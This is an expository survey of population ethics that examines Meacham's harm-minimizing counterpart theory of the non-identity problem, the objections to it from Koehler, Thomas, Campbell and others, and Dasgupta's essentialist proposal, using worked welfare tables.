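If A and B are the only options, both are permissible, since Eve has no complaint about not existing. If the options are instead A and C, Eve's expected welfare under C is close to 0, because non-existence counts as 0. C therefore harms her by almost 10, whereas A harms Adam by only 5, so the agent must choose A. Yet C is better than B for Adam and gives Eve a slight chance of a very good life. It is hard to believe that this slight chance makes it wrong to leave her out. The theory still lacks an acceptable treatment of risk, which parents and governments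 always face.

### Why the principle alone permits the girl to have her child at 14

In Meacham's version of Parfit's case, a girl can have a child at 14 or wait until she is 21. Her own welfare is 10 either way. A child born now would have a welfare of 5, and a child born later would have 10. The Harm Minimizing View's verdict depends entirely on whether the two children are counterparts.

| How we treat the two children | Harm of having a child at 14 | Harm of waiting | Verdict |
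|---|---|---|---|
| As different people | 0 | 0 | Both permissible |
| As counterparts | 5 | 0 | She must wait |

If the two children are different people, the boy born now exists in only one outcome. His peak is 5, the level he actually has, so having him does no harm. The child born later would also be at his peak. The principle alone therefore permits the girl to have her child at 14, and the non-identity problem returns. If the children are counterparts, the boy's peak is 10 and his mother has harmed him by 5.

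For Lewis, the choice between the two rows would depend on the conversation, but Meacham's rule for pairing people stays the same in every moral discussion. Meacham also offers three standards for judging such a rule, including that its verdicts should be plausible.

### The four conditions

The rule applies to each ordered pair of available outcomes. In other words, it pairs the people in outcome 1 with people in outcome 2, and then separately pairs the people in outcome 2 with people in outcome 1. Each pairing must meet four conditions:

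1. **One-to-one.** Nobody in the first outcome has more than one counterpart in the second, and no two people in the first share a counterpart.
2. **Before-choice match.** Anybody who exists before the choice has a counterpart who also exists before it, and who is exactly like her in every respect that the history of the world up to then settles.
3. **Saturation.** As many people in the first outcome as possible have counterparts in the second.
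4. **Minimization.** No other pairing that meets the first three conditions would give the first outcome less harm.

Meacham calls a counterpart relation that meets all four a saturating counterpart relation.

The second condition protects people who are already alive. The available outcomes share their history up to the choice, so everyone alive at that point has an exact match in each outcome. If a government impoverishes a living woman, the rule compares her with herself in the other outcomes, so the government can't hide her loss by comparing her with a poorer stranger.

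Saturation, the most distinctive condition, does not require the people in a pair to be alike. A man born in Lima in 2300 can be the counterpart of a woman born in Oslo in 2150, as long as neither exists yet and pairing them helps to pair as many people as possible.

Several pairings may meet all four conditions. For example, if two future people have the same welfare level, swapping their counterparts doesn't change the harm. Meacham includes the fourth condition mainly so that the choice among these pairings cannot affect what the agent ought to do.

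For a choice between two options, the whole procedure is as follows:

1. Take one option. Pair everyone who is alive at the time of the choice with herself in the other outcome.
2. Pair as many of the remaining people as possible, one to one. If there are several ways of doing this, use one that gives the option the least harm.
3. Find each person's peak. This is the higher of her own level and her counterpart's, or the higher of her own level and 0 if she has no counterpart.
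4. Subtract each person's level from her peak and add up the results. The total is the harm of the option.
5. Start again from the other option, with a fresh pairing. An option is permissible if the other one does no less harm.

With three or more options, a person's peak is her best level across all of them, which leads to difficulties of its own.

### Two small choices

In the girl's case, the first step pairs her with herself. That leaves one child in each outcome, and saturation requires the rule to pair them. Having the child at 14 then does 5 units of harm and waiting does none, so she must wait. It doesn't matter that the later child might have a different father or grow up in a different town, so the case is no harder than Ann's.

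The fourth condition makes no difference in the girl's case, because there is only one way to pair the children. It does matter in a choice between creating one person at 10 and creating two people, one at 10 and one at 5. In the outcome with one person, her peak is 10 whichever of the other two is her counterpart, so she suffers no harm. In the outcome with two people, only one of them can have a counterpart, and the amount of harm depends on which one does.

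| Who has the counterpart at 10 | Harm to the person at 10 | Harm to the person at 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The person at 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The fourth condition selects the first row. The person at 5 then has no counterpart, so her peak is 5 and she has no complaint. Both options are permissible, as most people would expect when the only difference is an extra person with a life worth living. Without the fourth condition, the rule could just as well have used the second row and forbidden the agent to add her.

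The direction of the pairing also matters in this example. Starting from the first outcome, the rule may make the person at 5 the counterpart of the person at 10, but starting from the second, the person at 5 has no counterpart. As in Lewis's theory, the relation need not be symmetric.

### Equal numbers of future people

The fourth condition also deals with a difficulty for Williams's proposal. Suppose Depletion led to two people with welfare levels of 2 and 8, and Conservation led to two others with levels of 3 and 12. Under Williams's decisional counterparts, the person at 3 could complain that she could have had 8. Meacham's rule gives each person only one counterpart, so there are two possible pairings.

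| Pairing | Harm of Depletion | Harm of Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with 3, and 8 with 12 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 2 with 12, and 8 with 3 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The first pairing minimizes the harm of each option, so the rule uses it in both directions. Depletion therefore harms both of the people who would exist under it, and nobody has a complaint about Conservation.

When two outcomes contain equal numbers of future people, pairing the best-off with the best-off, the second-best-off with the second-best-off, and so on always minimises harm. Hare reached the same comparison through his sequences of small changes, but Meacham uses it to say that particular people have been harmed.

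Since everyone has a counterpart in these cases, the difference in harm between two options equals the difference in total welfare. In the example, both differences are 5. So when two outcomes have the same number of people, the theory favours the one with more welfare, as Parfit's Same Number Quality Claim does.

It also supports Parfit's view that non-identity makes no moral difference. Suppose the disability in his two medical programmes lowers a child's welfare from 10 to 5. If the planners cancel Pregnancy Testing, 1,000 children a year will have 5 instead of 10. If they cancel Preconception Testing, 1,000 children a year will have 5, and saturation pairs them with the 1,000 different children who would have had 10. Either cancellation does 5,000 units of harm a year. Few theories based on harm to particular people can treat the two programmes alike.

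However, the four conditions can fail to pair a person with herself even when she would exist in both outcomes. Take Parfit's child in the wood, who is born long after a man leaves broken glass there. Suppose the child will have a welfare level of 10 if he buries the glass. If he leaves it, she will have a level of 5, and a second child will also exist as a side effect, with a level of 10. Neither child is alive when he chooses. The rule therefore pairs the second child with the first child as she would be if unhurt. This leaves the wounded child without a counterpart, so the rule implies that there is no harm. But the wounded child would have existed and been unhurt if he had buried the glass, so she has an ordinary complaint.

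The remedy is to match future people who would exist either way before pairing anyone else. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* describes a class of "wide" views that do this, first pairing each person with herself and then typically pairing as many of the others as possible. Meacham allows for further matching conditions ahead of his fourth. He does not claim that his four are the best set, but he thinks they give the same verdicts as the best set in most cases.

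### Policies that change how many people exist

Wolf did not settle how to treat people who have no counterpart because one policy leads to more people than the other. Meacham's theory can handle them without an extra rule. Suppose eight billion people are alive when the community chooses, and that Depletion is slightly better for them.

| | Depletion | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| People already alive | 8 billion at 10 | 8 billion at 9 |
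| Future people | 8 billion at 4 | 10 billion at 10 |
| Harm to people already alive | 0 | 8 billion |
| Harm to future people | 48 billion | 0 |

The rule compares people already alive with themselves, so Conservation harms each of them by 1. It pairs each of the eight billion future people under Depletion with someone at 10 under Conservation, so Depletion harms each of them by 6. The extra two billion people under Conservation have no counterparts, and since their lives are worth living, they add nothing to the harm Conservation does. The rule therefore requires the community to conserve.

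Unlike the Same Number Quality Claim, Meacham's theory applies even when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. It also avoids the problem that Roberts's argument from chances faced when Depletion led to three times as many people. If Depletion led to thirty billion future people at 4, ten billion of them would have counterparts at 10, and the harm of Depletion would rise to 60 billion. The other twenty billion would add no harm, but their existence would not count in favour of Depletion either.

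### The Repugnant Conclusion

The Repugnant Conclusion involves a more extreme trade-off between the number of people and their quality of life. Parfit states it for populations of at least ten billion, but Meacham imagines a choice between creating ten people with excellent lives, at welfare 100 each, and creating a vast population with lives barely worth living, at welfare 1 each. The ten people have a total welfare of 1,000, so total utilitarianism implies that creating 1,001 people at welfare 1 would be better.

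Parfit's conclusion is about which population is better. Meacham thinks such rankings matter only because of what they imply about what we ought to do, so he restates the conclusion in a strong version, on which the agent must create the vast population, and a weak version, on which the agent may create it.

The Harm Minimizing View avoids the strong version even without the pairing rule. If no one in either outcome has a counterpart in the other, everyone is as well off as she could be, and neither option harms anyone. But both options are then permissible, which is the weak version, and Meacham says most people reject that too.

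The pairing rule changes the verdict. The ten people at 100 have counterparts at 1, so creating them still does no harm. In the vast population, ten people have counterparts at 100, and each of them is 99 units below her peak. Everyone else in it has no counterpart and so is at her peak. Creating the vast population therefore does 10 × 99 = 990 units of harm, whatever its size, so the agent must create the ten.

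Meacham suggests that our intuitions work in a similar way. Even when we are told that two populations have no members in common, we tend to pair up as many people as we can when we compare them. He cites no evidence that people do this, but says it matters little because his theory gives the verdict he wants either way. Another possible explanation for the intuitions is that people think excellent lives have a kind of value that no number of drab lives can match.

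A variant of the case helps separate these explanations. Suppose the larger population is a billion people at 99 instead of 1. Someone who objects only to drab lives has no reason to avoid creating these excellent ones. But ten of the billion still have counterparts at 100, so creating the billion does 10 units of harm, while creating only the ten people at 100 does none. The theory therefore forbids creating the billion. In a milder case of his own, Meacham considers ten people at 10 and twenty at 9, and accepts that the agent must create the ten.

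This result depends on both the procreation asymmetry, which gives the extra excellent lives no weight, and saturation, which gives ten of the people at 99 a complaint. Without the pairing rule, the Harm Minimizing View would permit either population. So the same rule that excludes the vast population at 1 also makes a tiny difference in quality outweigh almost a billion excellent lives.

### The Absurd Conclusion

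Parfit's other unwelcome result is the Absurd Conclusion. In Meacham's version, this is the claim that it can make a moral difference whether people live at the same time or one after another, even if their welfare levels are the same. Suppose an agent can create either two people who live at the same time, with welfare levels of 10 and 20, or two people with those same levels, the second of whom is born after the first has died. It would be strange if only one of these choices were permissible.

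None of these people exists at the time of the choice, so the before-choice match does not apply. Saturation requires everyone to have a counterpart, and minimization pairs people at welfare level 10 with each other and people at 20 with each other. Everyone is then at her peak welfare, so neither option does any harm and both are permissible. The result is the same in Meacham's own example, where everyone has the same welfare level, for any number of people.

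The fourth condition is necessary when levels differ. Without it, the rule could pair equals with equals starting from the first outcome, but pair 10 with 20 and 20 with 10 starting from the second. The first option would then do no harm and the second would do 10 units of harm, only because the rule had matched people differently in the two directions.

### A relation for moral purposes only

A saturating relation is an odd counterpart relation for a follower of Lewis, because two people it pairs may have almost nothing in common. Meacham describes two ways of fitting his rule to Lewis's theory and does not choose between them.

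The first is to say that moral discussion always calls for a saturating relation. On this view, when we ask whether Ann's parents did wrong, Beth is Ann's counterpart, and it is false that Ann would not have existed if they had waited. Claim 4 is then false, as it is on Wrigley's proposal.

The second is to leave Lewis's relation alone and add another, which Meacham calls "counterpart*". Lewis's context-dependent relation still determines what Ann could have been and whether she would have existed. The counterpart* relation determines only whom we compare her with when we calculate harm. The two relations agree in most ordinary cases but can differ over future people. A biology lecturer can then truly say, even during a moral argument, that Ann would never have existed. Her parents' choice still does 5 units of harm, because Beth is her counterpart*.

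On this second reading, the theory no longer rejects claim 4. Instead, it must either give up claim 3, since it counts Ann as harmed even though she would not otherwise have existed, or replace the idea of being bad for someone with a technical substitute. Meacham admits that the result could reasonably be called only "person-affecting-ish". Thornley makes a similar point about wide views in general. These views require us to create a healthy person instead of an unhealthy one. If existing can't be better for a person than not existing, this is better for nobody, so the requirement is hard to reconcile with the person-affecting principle.

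But the second reading also avoids a technical problem. If a world contains two people who are exactly alike in every respect, including their surroundings, any relation based on similarity must treat them the same way, so it can't give them the different counterparts that the one-to-one condition requires. Meacham suggests getting round this by allowing several more finely drawn relations, all of which give the same verdicts. The second reading doesn't need this fix, because its relation isn't meant to measure similarity.

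Philosophers who reject Lewis's theory altogether can also use the procedure. Someone who agrees with Kripke that Ann could not have come from Beth's egg and sperm can still follow the steps, treating them as instructions for calculating harm rather than claims about who Ann could have been. Meacham accepts that the procedure is then less well motivated, and leaves others to decide whether its verdicts are attractive enough to make up for that. Thornley states the wide views as first using identity and then extending it, without relying on Lewis's account of possibility.

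A later theory uses counterparts for moral purposes only. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility*, considers endless futures in which people are born one at a time. He counts two people as counterparts if they are born at the same time in different futures. This means that the difference between them doesn't matter morally, and he says explicitly that it doesn't mean they are similar.

Jonsson applies this to an endless version of Depletion. Under Conservation, everyone has a welfare level of 2. Under Depletion, the first two people have 3 and everyone after them has 1. If no one exists in both futures, principles that compare each person only with herself can't rank the futures. If we pair people by time of birth, everyone from the third person onwards is worse off under Depletion, and a widely accepted principle for infinite populations ranks Conservation higher.

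Jonsson assumes one birth at a time, so he never has to decide what to do with people left unpaired, a problem Meacham solves with saturation and minimization. The two also argue in opposite directions. Jonsson derives the pairing from Parfit's No-Difference View, on which we should reason as if our choices did not change who exists. Meacham starts with a pairing rule and a principle about harm, and from these reaches Parfit's judgement about cases like the two medical programmes.

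## Objections to Meacham's rule: third options, paired strangers and extinction (2012 to the present)

Adding a third option to a choice can change Meacham's verdict on the first two, because a person's peak welfare is her highest level across all the available options. Suppose a woman can either have no child or have a daughter whose welfare will be 5, and her choice affects nobody else. Neither option does any harm, so both are permissible. Now suppose she could also give the same daughter a welfare level of 10, without making anyone else worse off. At 5, the daughter would be 5 units below her peak, so giving her a life at 5 is now wrong. Having no child is still permissible.

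This conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle of decision theory on which your preference between two options should not depend on what else is available. Someone who prefers soup to salad has no reason to switch to salad on hearing that there is also fish. Meacham states a version for moral theories, which has two parts:

1. If two options are both permissible in one choice, then in every choice that includes them, either both are permissible or both are wrong.
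2. If one option is permissible and another is wrong in one choice, then the other is wrong in every choice that includes both.

The woman's choice violates the first part of the principle. Melinda Roberts suggested in 2003 that there is no real conflict, because a full description of an outcome includes what the agent could have done instead. Having a daughter at 5 when 10 was possible is then a different outcome from having her at 5 when 10 wasn't possible. Meacham points out that no preferences could violate the principle if we described outcomes in that much detail. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that his theory violates it. Roberts (2017), in *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, defends the bolder claim that whether one outcome is morally worse than another may depend partly on a third.

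In later comments online, Meacham argues that ordinary moral judgements break the principle too, and borrows an example from Pete Graham. Two people are drowning in a lake full of crocodiles. If you can save only one of them, and would lose a leg doing so, you may either save that person or do nothing. But if you could save both and lose only the same leg, it would be wrong to save just one. A strict consequentialist can reject these judgements, but most people share them, and the woman's choice is similar. In both cases, the new option is better for somebody, and worse for nobody, than the option that becomes wrong. This violation is therefore a weak objection to the theory.

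### The Mere-Addition Paradox

Meacham also argues that we have to give up independence to solve the Mere-Addition Paradox, one of the four problems Parfit left open. The paradox concerns three possible populations, none of whose members exist yet.

| Option | Who would exist | Harm when all three options are available |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 people at 10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 10 people at 10 and 10 people at 5 | 40 |
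| Equal | 20 people at 9 | 10 |

Three judgements seem natural in pairwise choices. Between Small and Mixed, either is permissible, because Mixed only adds ten people whose lives are worth living. Between Mixed and Equal, the agent must choose Equal, which has the same number of people and a higher average (9 instead of 7.5). Between Small and Equal, the agent must choose Small. Anyone who denies this last judgement will find it hard to resist the Repugnant Conclusion when the numbers are larger.

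Meacham's theory supports all three. Between Small and Mixed, neither option harms anyone, because the ten extra people have no counterparts. Between Mixed and Equal, ten people in Mixed have 5 and could have had 9, for 40 units of harm, while ten in Equal have 9 and could have had 10, for 10 units. Between Small and Equal, Small does no harm and Equal again does 10 units.

But these judgements and the independence principle together leave the agent with nothing permissible when all three options are available:

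1. Small and Mixed are both permissible as a pair, so here they are either both permissible or both wrong.
2. Mixed is wrong when Equal is available, so Mixed is wrong here, and therefore Small is too.
3. Equal is wrong when Small is available, so Equal is wrong here as well.

Meacham proves that the contradiction remains if the agent must choose Mixed over Small, or if either Small or Equal is permissible. So anyone who keeps the three judgements and thinks some option is always permissible has to give up independence. Meacham gives it up and requires the agent to choose Small in the three-way choice, where Small does the least harm.

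The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that all three judgements are true. A total utilitarian rejects the third, because Equal has a total of 180 and Small only 100, and so can keep independence. Larry Temkin and others have responded to such cases by denying that "better than" is transitive. Meacham instead denies that what we ought to do depends on a ranking of outcomes fixed independently of which options are available. He gives the same answer to other philosophers' proofs that no theory of population ethics can meet every condition on some attractive list. Those proofs assume that such a ranking exists and matters.

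Third options may also undo one of the theory's earlier successes, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Harney (2023), in *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, credits an unpublished manuscript by Hinz and Rückert with showing that the theory fails to avoid it when there are three outcomes.

### Two happy children or none

James Patten gave Meacham a more awkward example, which Meacham calls Asymmetric Creation. An agent can create nobody, two people at welfare levels 5 and 10, or two people at 6 and 9. The rule pairs the person at 5 with the person at 6, and the person at 10 with the person at 9. Creating either pair therefore causes 1 unit of harm, since the person at 5 could have had 6 and the person at 9 could have had 10. Under the rule, the agent must create nobody.

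Most people would expect all three options to be permissible. Meacham suspects that they are unknowingly relying on independence, assuming that because creating each pair is permissible when the only alternative is to create nobody, it must still be permissible when the other pair is available. To show that this reasoning is unreliable, he offers Dominant Creation, in which the agent can create nobody, two people at 5 and 10, or two people at 10 and 20. Creating the pair at 5 and 10 would again be permissible if the only alternative were to create nobody. But when the pair at 10 and 20 is also available, creating the worse-off pair does 15 units of harm, and it does seem wrong, since both people could have had so much more.

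In Dominant Creation, however, one pair is better off than the other at both positions. In Asymmetric Creation, each pair has a total welfare of 15, and choosing one over the other only moves a unit of welfare between the better-off and the worse-off person. If the agent had to create one of the pairs, the theory would permit either. Meacham has shown that the two-option verdicts don't imply that all three options are permissible, but he has not given a reason to think that creating either pair is wrong.

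In 2021 Arden Koehler published a critique of Meacham's theory, which she had studied as a researcher at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Michelle Hutchinson, who reviewed the critique, pointed out that conflicts like Patten's could be very common, because almost any future could have been more equal or less equal. Meacham illustrates the point with three future people who could have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, or 2 each. Each future involves 1 unit of harm, while creating nobody involves none.

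On a larger scale, the theory can require extinction. Suppose eight billion people are alive and ten billion more will be born under either of two policies. Under one policy, half of the future people will have 11 units of well-being and half will have 9. Under the other, all of them will have 10. People already alive fare equally well under both. Each policy does 5 billion units of harm, because half of the future people could have had 1 unit more. If everybody instead stopped having children, each living person would lose half a unit. This third option does only 4 billion units of harm, so the theory requires it, even though every future life would have been well worth living.

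Meacham replies that counterparts do not cause the problem. Even if the same three people exist in both futures of his illustration, and we compare each of them only with herself, minimising harm still requires the agent to create nobody. He is right about the illustration, but real policies change who is born. If we compared people only with themselves, two policies with no future people in common would harm none of those people. Both policies would be permissible, and it would be wrong to stop having children if doing so made living people worse off. Saturation pairs these future people even though they are different people, so it makes Hutchinson's problem much more common.

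Meacham also considers not pairing future people at all, even with themselves. A woman could then permissibly give her child a life barely worth living when she could have given the same child a great life without any sacrifice. Koehler suggests instead denying that anyone really has more than two options, since every decision is about whether to do one particular thing. But Meacham could then no longer appeal to three-way choices to solve the Mere-Addition Paradox.

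### Comparing options two at a time

In the cases so far, adding an option has made a permissible option wrong. Adding an option can also make a wrong one compulsory, as in Campbell's version of a case from Ross's *Rethinking the person-affecting principle* (2015).

| Option | Anne | Bob | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Does not exist | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

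If only options 1 and 2 are available, the agent must choose option 2, which is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life. Adding option 3 makes option 1 compulsory, because Bob could then have had 1,000. Graham's crocodile example does not help, since option 3 is terrible for Anne and no sensible agent would choose it. Under the theory, the remedy for Bob's complaint that he has only 10 is that he should not have existed.

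Thomas avoids this by comparing the options two at a time. If one option should be chosen over each of the others in a two-way choice, it should also be chosen when all of them are available. In Ross's case, that is option 2. When there is no such option, Thomas uses a method from voting theory called beatpath. Each two-way comparison has a strength, which is how much reason there is to choose one option over the other, and a chain of comparisons is as strong as its weakest step. Option X is beatpath-better than option Y if some chain leading from Y to X is stronger than every chain leading back. An option is permissible if no other is beatpath-better.

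Thomas notes that one could combine this framework with Meacham's way of pairing people. The results are attractive if we measure a reason's strength by the difference in harm between two options. In the Mere-Addition Paradox, there is a reason of strength 30 to choose Equal over Mixed and one of strength 10 to choose Small over Equal. A chain of reasons therefore leads from Mixed to Small but none leads back, so Small is still the only permissible option. In Asymmetric Creation, no pairwise comparison favours either option, so all three options are permissible. In the example of the ten billion, the two policies also tie, and both beat having no more children.

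Abelard Podgorski uses a different kind of tournament, which Thornley explains in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. A person has a complaint against an option, compared with another, if it makes them worse off or gives them a miserable life they would not otherwise have had. Adding happy people can offset some of these complaints. One option defeats another if its remaining complaints are weaker in total. It covers the other if it also defeats everything that the other defeats. An option is permissible if no option covers it.

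Thornley objects with a case in which an agent can create Amy at 100, create Amy at 0 and Bobby at 2, or create only Bobby at 1. If only the first two options were available, the first would cover the second, because Bobby's 2 units offset very little of Amy's complaint. But the second option defeats the third, since Bobby is better off with 2 than with 1, while the first does not, since nobody exists in both the first and the third. Adding the third option therefore stops the first from covering the second, and it becomes permissible to leave Amy 100 units worse off merely because Bobby could have been slightly worse off.

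Podgorski compares people only with themselves. If we paired strangers as Meacham does, Amy at 100 would be the counterpart of Bobby in the option where he is the only child. The first option would then defeat the third by 99 and cover the second again. In this case, pairing strangers removes a problem with third options instead of creating one.

It cannot remove them all. Campbell proves that any theory that always permits harmless options must have at least one of four faults: a worse version of the problem in Ross's case, an absurd kind of sadism, permission to allow unlimited harm, or choices in which every option is wrong. The proof does not use cases in which the agent chooses between different possible people, so pairing such people does not avoid the result.

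One of Campbell's examples illustrates the sadism. An agent can create Ella alone at −9, create Ella and Fred at 1 each, or create Ella at −10 and Fred at 1,000. Campbell shows that two recent theories, by Michael McDermott and Joe Horton, permit the first option, in which the only life is miserable. Meacham's rule requires it, because it does 10 units of harm, while the second option does 999 and the third does 11. Thomas's method, combined with Meacham's pairing, selects the third option, which gives Ella the worst of her three possible lives.

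### Whether the theory requires extinction

Koehler's main objection involves only two options. In the year 2100, a council of nuclear powers considers destroying all life on Earth. If it does, six billion living people will lose 20 units of welfare each and another billion will lose 9 each, for a total of 129 billion units of harm. If it doesn't, ten trillion people with good lives will be born, along with one trillion whose lives are slightly worse than nothing, at −1 each. The bad lives amount to 1 trillion units of harm, which the good lives do not offset. Under Meacham's rule, the council must therefore destroy all life, however good the ten trillion lives would be.

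In 2012 Meacham had considered a milder version of this objection, that the procreation asymmetry obliges us to stop having children. He replied that our intuitions about extinction are mixed up with beliefs about a right to have children and the value of the human species. He also argued that not having a child changes the future too, and may lead to just as much harm as having one. The second reply is fair when applied to one couple, but it doesn't answer Koehler's example, because nobody would be left after the destruction to suffer further harm.

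Thomas agrees that other moral considerations might count against extinction, but doubts that they are strong enough to outweigh trillions of bad lives. Thomas also gives an example with no bad lives. Adam can have 10 and be the last person, or have 9 and be followed by two people who also have 9. The theory requires him to be the last, because only he has a complaint. So even if every future life were good, it would be wrong under the theory for people to continue the human race if doing so left them even slightly worse off overall.

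Meacham responded to Koehler with a version of the case that leaves out the killing and the loss of other species. The agent must create one of two populations on a new planet, where everyone will live in an experience machine. The first consists of seven billion people at a welfare level of −10. The second contains ten trillion people at 50, six billion at 10 and about one trillion at −1. Meacham admits that his untutored intuition probably favours the second, but says that being required to create the first doesn't strike him as that bad. He has no firm view about which theory is correct, and is sometimes drawn to total utilitarianism.

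Meacham's rule requires the first population. It pairs each of the seven billion people with someone at −1, for a total harm of 63 billion units, compared with about 994 billion for the second population. The revised case removes distractions, but it also makes the verdict look worse, because everyone in the required population is very unhappy, whereas about nine in ten people in the other would have excellent lives.

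Some people who replied to Koehler thought the extinction example only restated a disagreement with person-affecting views. If you object to destroying the world because of the good lives that would be lost, they argued, you already think there is reason to create happy people. If you object because of the suffering it would cause, the theory counts that suffering too, but there is more harm if the world continues. And if you think killing is wrong whatever the consequences, you should reject every theory that considers only welfare. One respondent, a total utilitarian, added that total utilitarianism would also favour extinction if there were more suffering than happiness. This respondent thought that no theory can fit all our intuitions, so we should judge theories by their underlying reasons. Koehler answered that some intuitions are more important than others, and that it is reasonable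 to keep the more important ones.

The respondents are right that the example won't move anyone who fully accepts Meacham's principle, but one can accept the procreation asymmetry without that principle. Thomas suggests that good lives can offset bad ones without giving us a reason to create them. On this view, creating a group of people whose lives would be good on average is permissible but not required. Thomas builds four theories around this idea, two of which pair future people. Both of those two require the council to spare the world in Koehler's example, because the future lives are good on average and the harm to the living then decides the matter.

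Offsetting has its own problem. If extra good lives can make up for bad ones, they can presumably also make up for losses to people who exist anyway. Adam could then permissibly accept 9 so that others may live. But it might also be permissible to reduce a happy population to lives barely worth living if enough extra people existed as a result.

Hutchinson's objection is harder to dismiss as a disagreement about person-affecting views, because it concerns futures in which everybody is happy. Narveson's slogan requires a theory to be neutral about making happy people, and a theory is not neutral if it often forbids us to make them because we could have distributed their happiness differently.

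### Pairing people who have nothing in common

Koehler also finds the pairing poorly motivated. Under Meacham's rule, other people may be obliged to bring about whichever outcome is better for you or your counterpart, even if only your counterpart would exist in that outcome and the two of you have nothing in common. Koehler shares the intuition that the two possible children of Parfit's 14-year-old girl are counterparts. But those children have the same mother, and each would be her first child. The rule would pair them even if they had no such connections.

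Thomas discusses David Boonin's example of an odd pair, in which someone can create either a horse or a human being. Even a horse with a good life has relatively low welfare, but it does not seem wrong to choose the horse. If horses matter morally, however, saturation makes the human being the horse's counterpart, so creating the horse harms it. Thomas suggests that a better relation might pair humans with humans but not with horses. That would bring back a similarity requirement.

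A person's complaint can also depend on strangers in a way that is hard to explain. Suppose one policy leads to the birth of Ines in Lima, with a welfare level of 5, and another leads to the birth of a different person, with a level of 10. The rule pairs the two, so Ines has a complaint of 5 against the first policy. If the first policy also leads to the birth of Olga in Oslo, with a level of 10, the rule minimises harm by pairing the second policy's person with Olga instead. Ines then has no complaint, although nothing has changed about her life or about what the government could have done for her.

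Thomas's main reservation is that the rule is inconsistent over time, which Parfit's child in the wood can illustrate. In a version where leaving the broken glass also brings a second child into existence, the rule lets the man leave the glass if he decides before either child is born. If he decides the day after the first child is born, the rule pairs her with herself and requires him to bury the glass, even though the outcomes are the same.

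Like the wide views that Thornley describes, Thomas's alternative first pairs each person who would exist either way with herself, so the wounded child has a complaint no matter when the man decides. For everyone else, Thomas considers all the ways of pairing as many people as possible and treats each as equally likely to be correct. Either Ines or Olga might be paired with the person at 10 under the other policy. The loss is 5 in one case and 0 in the other, so it averages 2.5. Under the stricter of Thomas's two theories that pair future people, this average loss makes the first policy wrong, whereas Meacham permits both policies. Under the other theory, the additional good life offsets the loss, so both policies are permissible.

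This makes the pairing less arbitrary, but it still compares strangers. Harney objects to all theories that do so, including Hare's comparison of whoever fits a description and Ralf Bader's approach, which matches lives one to one regardless of whose they are. One objection is that these theories cannot distinguish harming a particular person from merely having a worse-off person exist instead of a better-off one. Meacham keeps that distinction for people who are already alive but gives it up for future people, as anyone who agrees with Parfit about the two medical programmes will want him to.

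Harney's deeper objection is that such theories are not really person-affecting, which resembles Thornley's point about wide views. A theory can take into account how good each life is for the person living it, or the difference between two people's lives, but neither amounts to a loss for Ann. Ann would have a complaint of her own only on Meacham's first reading of the rule, on which Beth really is who Ann would have been, but the rule pairs them without regard to what they are like.

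## Dasgupta's claim that the child who matters could have had other origins (2016 to 2018)

Harney complains that a theory can pair Ann with Beth without finding any loss that belongs to Ann. Dasgupta claims to find such a loss in *Essentialism and the Nonidentity Problem* (2018), which has circulated since 2016. He argues that the four claims about Ann's parents can all be true because "the child" is ambiguous. It can refer to either of two things that are both located where Ann is. If the couple had waited, one would never have existed, and the other would have existed and had a better life.

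### A statue, a lump of clay and a crowd

This is less strange than it sounds, because many philosophers already accept something like it about ordinary objects. A sculptor shapes a lump of clay into a horse. If somebody squashes the horse flat, the statue no longer exists but the lump does. Nothing can both survive and fail to survive, so the statue and the lump seem to be two things, although they fill the same space and consist of the same clay.

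In 1975 Allan Gibbard described a case in which a statue and the lump of material it is made of begin and end together. They have the same shape, weight and history, and differ only in what could have happened to them. The lump could have survived being squashed but the statue could not, because the shape is essential only to the statue.

Fairchild observes that many philosophers, once they allow that a ring and the metal composing it are two things in one place, see no principled reason to stop at two. There would also be a thing that perishes if the ring's engraving wears away, though the ring would survive. On the resulting view, every ordinary object shares its place with many others that differ from it only in which properties are essential to them.

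Dasgupta calls a view of this kind unlimited essentialism and applies it to people. The crowd in Ann's place would include the following entities. The first column gives what makes each one the entity it is, and the other columns show whether it would have existed if something had gone differently before Ann's birth.

| What makes it that entity | If the mother had eaten a different breakfast while pregnant | If the couple had waited a month | If the mother had waited and had a child with another man |
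|---|---|---|---|
| Its egg, its sperm and that breakfast | No | No | No |
| Its egg and sperm | Yes | No | No |
| Being this couple's first child | Yes | Yes | No |
| Being this mother's first child | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Claim 4, that Ann would not have existed if her parents had waited, is true of the entity that could only have come from its actual egg and sperm. But the couple's first child, in the third row, would still have existed if they had waited, with a welfare level of 10 instead of 5. Conceiving now was therefore bad for that child, even on the comparative account of harm, and the parents' choice can be wrong for that reason.

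Wrigley had to deny Kripke's view that a person's origin is essential to her. On Dasgupta's proposal, Kripke can be right about one of the things that occupy Ann's place, as long as a different one is what matters morally. Dasgupta thinks that Wolf, in the collection edited by Roberts and Wasserman, came close to this idea but conflated it with the de dicto reply. That reply compares two different children who fit one description, whereas Dasgupta's proposal concerns a single thing that exists in both outcomes.

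### Sabita's breakfast

Sabita lives in an imaginary community whose members think that if a mother had eaten a different breakfast on the tenth day of pregnancy, she would have had a different child. Sabita could have eaten rice that morning but chose mouldy bread, knowing that the mould would give her child a lasting impairment. When her daughter complains, Sabita answers that if she had eaten the rice, her daughter would never have existed, and that her daughter's life is well worth living.

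Nobody outside the community will accept this excuse. Sabita may be mistaken about what is essential to a child, but unlimited essentialism allows a more charitable explanation. Something in the daughter's place has the breakfast as an essential property, and the neighbours may have used their word for "child" to refer to such things all their lives. If so, Sabita's sentence is true in her language. She still acted wrongly, because something else in the daughter's place would still have existed, and been healthy, if she had eaten the rice.

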